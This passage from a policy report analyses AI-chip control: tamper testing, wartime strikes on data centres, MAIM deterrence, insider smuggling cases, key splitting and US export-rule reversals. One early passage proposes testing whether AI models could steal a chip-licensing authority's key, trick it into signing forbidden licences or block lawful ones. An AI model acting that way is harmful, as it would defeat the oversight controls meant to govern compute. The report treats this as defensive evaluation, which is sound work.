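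To test tamper evidence, the organisers could mix altered chips with untouched ones and ask inspectors to pick out the altered ones. This would show how many altered chips the inspectors missed and how often they raised false alarms. The organisers could then use these error rates to decide how many chips inspectors should examine in a real data centre.

Remote attack needs a separate test. According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start models outside and inside the network. AISI or another body could also build a replica licensing authority, with defenders on duty, and test whether AI models could steal its key, trick it into signing forbidden licences, or block lawful licences until chips began to stop working.

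A prototype that survived these tests would probably be safe from smugglers and most criminals. The result would be weaker evidence that it was safe from states, because their agencies would have little reason to reveal their best methods in a public contest. If a university team broke the prototype cheaply, that would be more conclusive, because any state could do the same.

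## What war does to controlled computing

A public contest cannot test how hardware control would hold up in a war, when an enemy can bomb or occupy a data centre. War can damage control in four ways. If an enemy destroys chips, nobody can misuse them, but the controller may be unable to tell destroyed chips from missing ones. If an enemy seizes chips, the controller may no longer be able to limit their use. If inspectors leave, the controller no longer knows where the chips are, even if the fighting never reaches them. If fighting stops the chip factories, the controller loses its power over the supply of new chips.

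The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about destruction and the loss of inspectors. No army is known to have captured a large stock of AI chips or disabled a leading chip factory, so the other two effects must still be inferred.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another strike landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work.

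Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", which have separate buildings, power and cooling so that one can fail without the others. Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that roughly 60 services were disrupted, that fire crews shut off the power and generators, and that water from fire-suppression systems did further damage. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company lost service. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the zones were supposed to back each other up, and that some customers could not legally move their data to a working region abroad.

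The damage lasted much longer than the first outage suggested. In April, a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles. On 15 September, AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

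AWS has said that it is replacing equipment in the UAE, but not how many servers burned, how many it salvaged, or how many contained AI chips. A controller would need to know all of this. An attacker can put a data centre out of action without harming any chips by hitting its cooling units and generators, which stand in the open, according to analysts quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Suppose the owner of 10,000 licensed chips reports after a strike that 2,000 of them burned. A location check cannot confirm this, because a destroyed chip and a hidden chip with its power off both fail to reply. Inspectors would have to find the remains and match serial numbers, possibly during further attacks.

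War also gives honest owners reasons to hide and move their machines. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive said the company was reluctant to say where all its Gulf data centres were, in case "bad actors" found them. Customers have started asking for arrangements that would let them move a system to another country. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UAE may spread its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, and officials have hinted at building underground. Owners could still tell a controller the locations in confidence. But inspectors hunting for a secret project would look for scattered, buried and unlisted buildings, and in a region at war many lawful data centres might fit that description.

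The strikes also suggest that an enemy could target the servers that would issue licences for chips with off-switches. If three sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all three failing that year would be one in a million. But the failures would not be independent in a war, because an enemy may attack all three sites in one night. If the attack succeeded, chips would soon stop working even in countries far from the war. A licensing authority would therefore need servers on several continents with a signing key at each, which would give thieves more places to steal a key.

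### When inspectors leave

Inspectors can quickly lose track of a stockpile, as they did with Iran's enriched uranium. Until June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, visited Iranian sites almost daily. It stopped its inspections when Israel began bombing several of those sites on 13 June. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

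The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says those 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. A year later, the IAEA could not say how much uranium Iran had or where it was. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the highly enriched material survived. Iran had stored some of it in a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance but not what the vehicles were carrying.

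Inspectors had also planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Inspectors were absent for the first few weeks because of the danger, and after that mostly because of politics. Iran agreed to procedures for renewed inspections in September 2025 but ended the agreement in November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that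 military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Iran has still allowed visits to its Bushehr power plant. The war caused only part of the problem, because the IAEA had already lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

A war between parties to a chip agreement could follow the same course, with inspectors leaving for their safety and the host then refusing to readmit them. However, chips would be harder than uranium to use in secret. Uranium can sit in a tunnel without power, but 100,000 H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites and intelligence agencies might notice that power use. Hidden chips also lose most of their value within several years, while uranium remains usable. Chips with an off-switch would stop working without new licences, even if inspectors were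 gone.

In other ways, losing chip inspectors would be worse. Iran would have to enrich its uranium further and then build a weapon, but a data centre operator could switch from permitted to forbidden work the day the inspectors left. The damage would also be harder to assess afterwards. Inspectors returning to Iran could learn much of what had happened to the uranium by weighing it and measuring its enrichment. Without trustworthy records, counting the chips in a data centre would not show whether they had trained a forbidden model while the inspectors were away. The operator could also have copied any such model and sent it anywhere.

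### What a captor could do with the chips

An army that captured a data centre could bring its own data and software, so it would not need the owner's. How soon it could use the chips would depend on their controls and on the condition of the building. The times below are rough inferences from how the hardware works.

| State of the captured chips | What the captor needs | Earliest useful work |
|---|---|---|
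| Legacy chips in an undamaged building | Power, skilled operators and software | Days |
| Legacy chips in a damaged building, or moved elsewhere | New power, cooling and network equipment as well | Months |
| Off-switch chips that still have power | Operators | Days, until the allowance runs out |
| Off-switch chips after a power cut | A stolen key, or laboratory work on each chip | Possibly years for a large stock |
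| FlexHEG chips that have blown their fuses | Replacement chips | Never |

Whoever captured an undamaged site could benefit from even a short occupation. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a common estimate for the training of GPT-4, in about six days. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, but the captor could spend weeks training a newer one. One proposal for guarded data centres assumes that a thief would need months to put stolen chips to use. That seems reasonable for chips the thief has to carry away and reinstall, but too optimistic for a site captured with its staff and power supply intact.

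If the chips have Petrie's embedded off-switch, the retreating owner could lock every chip in the building at once by cutting the electricity, which would wipe their allowances. The captor would then have to unlock them one by one. This protection fails if the captor holds the signing key, which is possible if the captor is one of the governments that issue licences. If the chips needed licences from both the United States and China, neither country could use chips it captured from the other.

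Legacy chips have no such lock, so their owner would have to destroy them before leaving. Staff might not manage this if they had only hours. They would also be destroying property worth billions of dollars because of a forecast that the enemy was about to arrive, and any delay in giving the order would help the captor.

### When the chip factories stop

Chip factories are the controller's main means of recovering control, and most of the leading ones are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An invasion or blockade could stop TSMC's production without damaging any installed chips. The controller could then no longer promise new chips to buyers who obeyed the rules, or replace chips with stolen keys.

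Legacy chips would also stay important for longer. Suppose computing power had been doubling yearly and a war halted chip production a year after all new chips gained controls. Legacy chips would then stay at about half of total computing power, instead of falling to a quarter over the following year. Scarcity would make each of them more valuable to smugglers and more tempting to an army. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, so replacing a destroyed one would probably take longer.

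A halt would affect countries unequally. If Chinese factories kept working while TSMC's were idle, a growing share of new AI chips would come from outside American control. But China would suffer too, because it still relies on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes, some bought legally and some smuggled. The halt would also slow the growth of the most powerful AI projects everywhere. A war that stopped every advanced factory might therefore delay dangerous AI, even though it would also remove the best tool a controller has for delaying it.

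### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would use the threat of attack to hold limits on AI in place. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack first and survive.

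Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state reached superintelligence alone, it might be able to disarm or dominate every other state, so its rivals would have reason to stop it first. AI projects are expensive, conspicuous and slow to replace, so rivals could sabotage them, beginning with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each government would hesitate to race for dominance. They argue that this deterrence already exists in outline and could be stable if governments maintain it. They recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

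MAIM would limit the use of chips by threat, in a world where rivals have not agreed on licences or inspections. It would not itself locate all the chips or determine who gets new ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes separate controls on the supply of chips to keep them from terrorists. If the threat worked, it could remain effective after an off-switch failed, because a missile strike, unlike the off-switch, does not depend on a signing key.

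### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, makes this threat part of a treaty. *AI 2040* gives the deal about an even chance of failing or decaying within ten years, so Plan A includes preparations for its collapse. The world would keep building AI chips under the deal, and if the two sides resumed racing, those additional chips would make the race faster and more dangerous. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to remove them at that point. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* classes this mechanism as a version of MAIM.

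The arrangement would work as follows:

1. The United States puts the AI chips it builds after the deal begins in Mongolia, next to China. China puts its own in Canada, next to the United States.
2. Each side equips its sites so that it can destroy them quickly.
3. If the deal collapses, each side wrecks its own chips as it leaves, because it could not defend them and does not want its rival to capture them.
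4. Both sides fall back on reserves agreed in advance. These hold much less computing power, in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal.

The reserves could also hold things that would make a renewed race safer, such as AI models built with costly safety features, or special chips that can run only those models.

Placing the chips near the rival's border is meant to leave their owner no sensible choice but to destroy them itself, with no missiles fired. If the chips were further away, their owner might hope to defend them, and the two sides might fight over them. One side might keep its chips while the other lost its own, or both might decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble. Plan A also considers giving the rival kill switches, which would serve the same purpose without moving any chips.

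Canada and Mongolia might not cooperate. Friedman objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states with their own interests. Either could demand payment, security guarantees or a share of the computing power, or could change its mind after an election. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so the United States would need cooperation from one of them to bring in equipment. Friedman adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a relationship stable. Kill switches would avoid relying on host countries but would bring back the risk of hijacking.

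The reserves might not restore the old balance either. If algorithms became ten times more efficient during the deal, a reserve equal to a country's entire stock at the start could do ten times as much work as that stock originally could, and neither side can destroy knowledge that researchers have already published. Hidden chips would also matter more. If each side's reserve were 10 million H100-equivalents, the 2.8 million that the other side might be hiding in the scenario would equal 28 per cent of that reserve.

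### Knowing when to act

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objected to Plan A because there would be no warning as clear as a missile on radar. This is a bigger problem for a government deciding whether to order a bombing. One researcher who built a quantitative model of attacks on AI computing found that strikes on the chip supply chain cause the most delay when they come early. At that stage there is little evidence that the target is dangerous. By the time an AI model's abilities frighten a rival government, its developer will probably have installed most of the chips it needs.

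Governments may also have very little time to respond. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that during a long slowdown, more and more companies and countries would gather enough chips and knowledge to cause an explosive advance in AI. A project that secretly switched to banned software techniques might reach superintelligence within a week. Anyone who suspected a rival of planning this would be tempted to go first. If the one-week estimate is even roughly right, a government that took two weeks to interpret the evidence would act too late.

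Defenders of MAIM can answer that rivals could announce a series of escalating responses, so that a suspicious government could begin with a warning or a small act of sabotage instead of bombing. A mistaken cyberattack is less likely to start a war than a mistaken missile strike. The treaty version handles this better because its trigger could be an act that everyone can see instead of a judgement about AI. The parties could agree to destroy their chips if one of them expelled inspectors, cut the monitoring links or moved troops towards a site. These triggers would not catch a government that left the inspectors in place and cheated somewhere else.

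Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors raises a further doubt about MAIM, under which states would show rivals their data centres while those rivals threaten to attack them. The information that reassures a rival also identifies targets. Iran has refused regular monitoring under such a threat, and Oracle is not publicising the locations of its sites. However, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces for years under New START, although each was a target of the other's missiles. Both could retaliate, and both wanted information about the other. Inspection under threat is therefore more plausible between two strong powers than between a strong power and a weaker one.

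### Unequal stakes

Deterrence is weaker when one side has less to lose. Suppose the United States has 80 million H100-equivalents under the deal and China has 20 million, with reserves of 8 million and 2 million. If only the reserves survived, the United States would still have four times as much computing power as China, but it would have lost 72 million H100-equivalents to China's 18 million. The economic damage could be much more unequal than the hardware losses if American companies had come to rely on AI for most of their work. China could therefore threaten to end the deal with less to lose than the United States.

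Proportional reserves partly address this objection, because the weaker party could not overtake the stronger one by shutting everything down. Negotiators could also let the more dependent country keep a larger reserve. But they would have to agree on how dependent each country was, and this would change every year as businesses adopted AI.

Under MAIM the imbalance may be reversed, with the threat of attack restraining China much more than the United States, which is ahead in the race. The model of attacks assumes that China has about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, falling to 9 per cent by the time of a strike. China would have to hit many more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to reach across an ocean. An attack on American supply would also cut off the Nvidia chips that China imports or smuggles. The researcher concludes that a pre-emptive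 Chinese strike would be almost infeasible.

States with hardly any AI chips complicate both schemes. If such a state had nuclear weapons and expected to be left behind, it could threaten the data centres of both leading states. Neither could deter it by threatening to destroy its chips, because it would have so few.

### Projects too scattered to stop

Even a successful attack may achieve less than the attacker hopes, because factories keep making chips. A country that starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles it every year adds 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second. If an enemy destroys 90 units at the start but leaves production alone, the country will have 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400. By then it will be less than five months behind its original schedule.

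The model of attacks gives a similar result using more detailed assumptions. Destroying between half and 90 per cent of a country's current computing power hardly changes when it could build superintelligence. Attacks on the supply chain cause a maximum delay nearly ten times as long, and combining the two keeps the attack effective later in AI development. Sustained strikes on each new data centre work best, but in none of the scenarios does an attack in the last year before superintelligence delay it by more than three years. Attackers would need to hit several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power.

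The victim can also respond by concentrating its surviving computing power in one project. In the model, giving 90 per cent of it to the leading developer cancelled most of the delay from a combined strike. After a weaker attack, such as one limited to chip supply, the leading project could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. A blockade of Taiwan intended to slow that project might therefore speed it up. The government would probably also move the project into protected buildings under military secrecy, where inspectors could not see it.

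A little real evidence comes from the Gulf, where EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion worth of major AI projects generally continued after the strikes, although insurance costs rose sharply and Iran kept threatening the companies involved. Investors there are pursuing profit under the protection of friendly governments, and a state that believed its survival depended on AI would have a stronger reason to keep building.

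The model leaves out several factors that could help the attackers. It assumes that the victim keeps spending on schedule, but investors and insurers might abandon data centres that an enemy had shown it could destroy. It also considers only attacks on computing hardware, not attacks on researchers or power stations, or the theft or corruption of AI models. Cyberattacks might slow a project at a much lower risk of war, although defenders would repair the weaknesses that each attack exposed.

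Supporters of deterrence can also argue that a delay of one to three years is worth having if governments use it to negotiate. The researcher doubts that the delay would help safety work, because a country that had just lost its data centres to missiles would more likely spend it on weapons and secrecy than on inspections. The threat of attack is more useful for negotiation before anyone carries it out. A government that needed thirty years of delay and could gain at most three from each campaign would have to go to war at least ten times.

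## Sabotage and betrayal by insiders

Bribing a data centre employee costs far less than bombing the data centre, and is much less likely to start a war. Hardware control depends on people at every stage. Engineers design the licence check, sales staff vouch for customers, officials hold the keys, and inspectors count the machines. They all have authorised access, so a corrupt insider's actions can look like ordinary work.

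| Insider | What they could do | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Plant a flaw in the licence check; leak the design | A second team reviews the circuits, or someone uses the flaw |
| Factory and server-maker staff | Alter chips during production; ship to a false customer | Sample chips differ from the design; serial numbers turn up in the wrong country |
| Data-centre operators | Switch off monitoring; report working chips as scrapped | Counts or power use do not match the records |
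| Officials who hold keys | Sign forbidden licences; copy a key; refuse to sign | Unexplained licences appear in a public log |
| Inspectors | Warn the owner; accept a false record; look away | A second team gets a different result |

A copied key is especially hard to notice before someone uses it, because the original stays in place. Factory staff pose a particular risk to Petrie's embedded off-switch. A worker who recorded the secrets written into some of its security blocks could unlock those blocks, but not the ones that use public keys.

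### The dummy servers

The largest alleged insider case so far involves existing US export controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server-maker, with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the three men deceived it.

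According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. At roughly $400,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, or a tenth of what a frontier developer typically trains on.

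Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment as recounted in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

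The conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers for an audit in August 2025, then used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Prosecutors say a surveillance camera recorded Sun and a broker loosening serial-number labels with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The counts also include conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. It also reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the allegations against them remain unproven.

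If the prosecutors are right, a few people could control what the compliance reviewers, company auditors and government inspectors saw. Adding checks helps much less if one trick can defeat several of them, as the warehouse of replicas was meant to do. Inspectors can easily detect this particular trick by testing whether the hardware starts up or can sign a random challenge, since a replica can do neither.

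Nvidia and the government have also come under suspicion. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in 2025 and said a senior official had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and there are no public charges. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an inquiry slowed down for good reasons or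 bad ones, which is a problem for any regime in which officials decide whom to investigate.

### Stolen designs and planted flaws

Courts have convicted several engineers of stealing chip technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August a judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for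 stealing AI trade secrets*).

Taiwan punished a similar theft more severely. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison. He had joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, and obtained secrets about TSMC's most advanced process from former colleagues, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Three other TSMC engineers received two to six years, according to Taiwan News. The ruling was open to appeal. An American engineer who took secret technology for detecting missile launches received 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

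None of these thefts unlocked a chip, but stolen designs can weaken the controller's power over supply by helping others make their own chips. The most damaging precedent comes from nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Iranian uranium that inspectors lost track of in 2025 came from a programme built on those designs. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

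Stolen chip designs are harder to use than stolen centrifuge designs. Pakistan could buy or make most of the parts for a centrifuge, but a state with TSMC's secrets would still need lithography machines that only ASML makes. A leaked design for an off-switch could be useful much sooner, because it would show a laboratory which circuits to attack.

A flaw that a designer plants on purpose can go unnoticed for decades. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They had the machines rigged so they could read customers' messages, and most employees did not know. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, but the full story became public only in 2020, after the CIA had sold its stake.

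After Crypto AG, China would have good reason to distrust chips with an off-switch from an American company, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Petrie's proposal to mix several designs of security block on one chip could help. If Chinese and American teams each designed some of the blocks, a flaw planted by one team would not compromise the other team's blocks. However, either team could still sabotage its own blocks so that they stopped working on command, which would disable the whole chip.

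### Splitting a key

An authority can avoid relying on any one official by requiring *k* of *n* key-holders to agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two holders together should be able to recover it. The authority draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and gives each holder one point on the line, such as (1, 7) or (2, 9). Two holders can draw the line through their points and find the 5, but a single holder learns nothing about the key because a line can be drawn from one point to any value on the axis. If the authority wants three holders to agree, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real keys are much larger numbers, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.

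If the holders reassembled the key on one computer, whoever ran that computer could copy it. Later methods avoid this by having each holder produce part of a signature, so the whole key never has to exist in one place.

Suppose each of five holders has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupted by a bribe or threat. If three must agree, a takeover needs at least three corrupt holders. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to 0.86 per cent. If four must agree, the chance of a takeover falls to 0.05 per cent.

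Honest holders can also be ill, travelling or cut off by a war. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. When three must agree, three absences lock everyone out, which happens 0.86 per cent of the time. When four must agree, two absences are enough, and the risk rises to 8.1 per cent.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of takeover | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
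| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best threshold depends on what the key does. An authority that uses a firmware key four times a year can usually wait a week for an absent holder, so it could require four or even five signatures. An authority that uses a key to issue daily licences cannot wait as long. Corrupt holders can also cause a lockout by refusing to sign, and a higher threshold makes this easier.

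The risk also depends on how long corrupt holders stay in their posts. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt each year, and the authority replaces all five every year, the chance of at least one takeover in ten years under a three-of-five rule is about 8 per cent. If nobody replaces the holders or catches the corrupt ones, each has a 65 per cent chance of being corrupt by the end of the tenth year, and the chance that at least three are is 77 per cent. But frequent replacement means that more people will have held a share of the key, so the authority would have to issue new shares each time and make sure that former holders' shares no longer worked.

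### When key-holders fall together

These figures assume that corrupting one holder makes it no easier to corrupt the next. If all five work for the same government, one order from its leader might corrupt them all at once. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the chance of takeover is at least 10 per cent, whether three holders must agree or all five.

A recruiter who reaches only some of the holders can also do a lot of damage. Suppose one intelligence agency has a 2 per cent chance of controlling three particular holders, perhaps because they trained together, and the original 10 per cent risks apply otherwise. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of takeover rises from 0.86 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. Under a four-of-five rule, it rises from 0.05 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, because the agency still needs one of the other two holders.

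Real insiders often have such connections. Chen's sources at TSMC were people he had worked with. Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA and Robert Hanssen for the FBI, which had separate security departments, but in 1985 each man offered secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. They betrayed some of the same Soviet officials who were secretly helping the United States, so the KGB could check one man's information against the other's. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994 but did not catch Hanssen until 2001, 22 years after he first sold secrets to the Soviet Union.

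Holders from different countries are harder to corrupt together, but the voting rule must account for who controls them. If three of five holders are American and two are Chinese, a three-of-five rule lets the US government act alone. A safer rule would give each country three holders and require two signatures from each. With a 10 per cent risk of corruption per holder, the chance of takeover would be about 0.08 per cent. Even if one government ordered all its own holders to sign, the chance that at least two of the other country's holders were corrupt would be only 2.8 per cent.

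That last figure is probably too low, because a government that decided to break the agreement would work hard to recruit the two foreigners it needed. The rule also makes lockout fairly likely. Absences alone would cause it 5.5 per cent of the time, and either government could cause it on purpose. The holders would also need signing devices from different makers, because a planted flaw like Crypto AG's could let an outsider forge the signatures of honest people.

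### Paying insiders to talk

The more people a betrayal requires, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person who knows about a smuggling scheme has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a scheme with 20 participants has an 18 per cent chance of exposure each year, and one with 200 has an 87 per cent chance. Smugglers can reduce the risk of exposure by telling people only what they need to know, while controllers can encourage reporting by offering informants money and protection.

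The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill from the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would do this for American export controls. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected as a result of their information. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open a secure reporting website within 120 days of the law's enactment and investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not dismiss or harass people who made lawful reports. Fines from export violations would pay for the programme.

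The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June the House had still not acted on the Senate bill, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, so the programme remained a proposal.

Whistleblowers already have some options. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme that covers export violations, and a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over certain kinds of fraud. Asianet Newsable reports that the Chip Security Act, the bill that would make chipmakers track their products, would also require them to report credible signs of diversion. Managers at those companies may prefer not to know about diversion, but a reward gives warehouse workers a reason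 to report it even if their managers don't.

PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* notes that the House bill as introduced would open the awards to non-US citizens, which matters because much of the evidence is in warehouses in Southeast Asia. However, the bill would pay only if the government collected a fine of more than $1 million, and a shell company that has closed may have nothing left to collect. The Senate bill would also exclude federal employees who learn of a violation as part of their duties. An official who learned at work that a colleague was selling licences might therefore get no reward, even though key-holders and inspectors are among the insiders whose corruption would do the most harm.

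Rewards also attract false reports from people who are mistaken, greedy or working for a competitor. BIS would have to sort through these within its 60-day limit, and a rival could try to overwhelm it with plausible tips. Under a treaty, a false tip could help end the agreement.

Whistleblowers would face much greater risks under a treaty than under export law. Someone who exposed a secret data centre run by their own government might face prison for treason, and could not collect a share of a fine, because no court would impose one. The treaty's members would have to offer whistleblowers, and probably their families, asylum and provide a way to make contact that their home government could not monitor.

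## Changes of government and policy

A government can openly let chips through by changing its rules, whereas a corrupt official would have to hide doing so. The control then ends without anyone stealing a key or tampering with a chip. The government has given up the control rather than lost it, but this may make little difference to anyone who was relying on it.

The United States has the fullest record of such changes, because it has rewritten its rules for AI chips repeatedly since January 2025.

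### Five reversals in 22 months

The table counts a decision as a reversal if it undid an earlier rule, ban or official position. New restrictions on sales that used to be legal do not count.

| Date | Decision | Direction | What it reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Nothing |
| 9 April 2025 | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter | Nothing |
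| 13 May 2025 | BIS abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | The rule, after 4 months |
| July 2025 | The government promises to license H20 sales | Looser | The H20 ban, after 3 months |
| 29 September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Tighter | Nothing |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser | The rule, after 6 weeks |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump allows H200 sales to China for a 25% share | Looser | A ban on chips of that class, after 38 months |
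| 15 January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for the H200 sales | Carries out the December decision | Nothing further |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for five more countries and for rented computing power | Tighter | The May 2025 retreat from wider licensing, after 18 months |

By this count, the government reversed itself five times in 22 months, or about once every four and a half months. The gaps between reversals were about two months, four months, one month and eleven months. Counting the H20 ban, which stopped sales that had been legal, would make six.

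The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, limited how many chips some countries could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

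The H20 ban shows that the announced duration of a control can be a poor guide to how long it lasts. Nvidia had designed this weakened chip to stay within the earlier limits on sales to China. On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the new requirement would last for the "indefinite future", according to a company filing (Nvidia, 2025), but it lasted only three months. Even so, the ban led Nvidia to report a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

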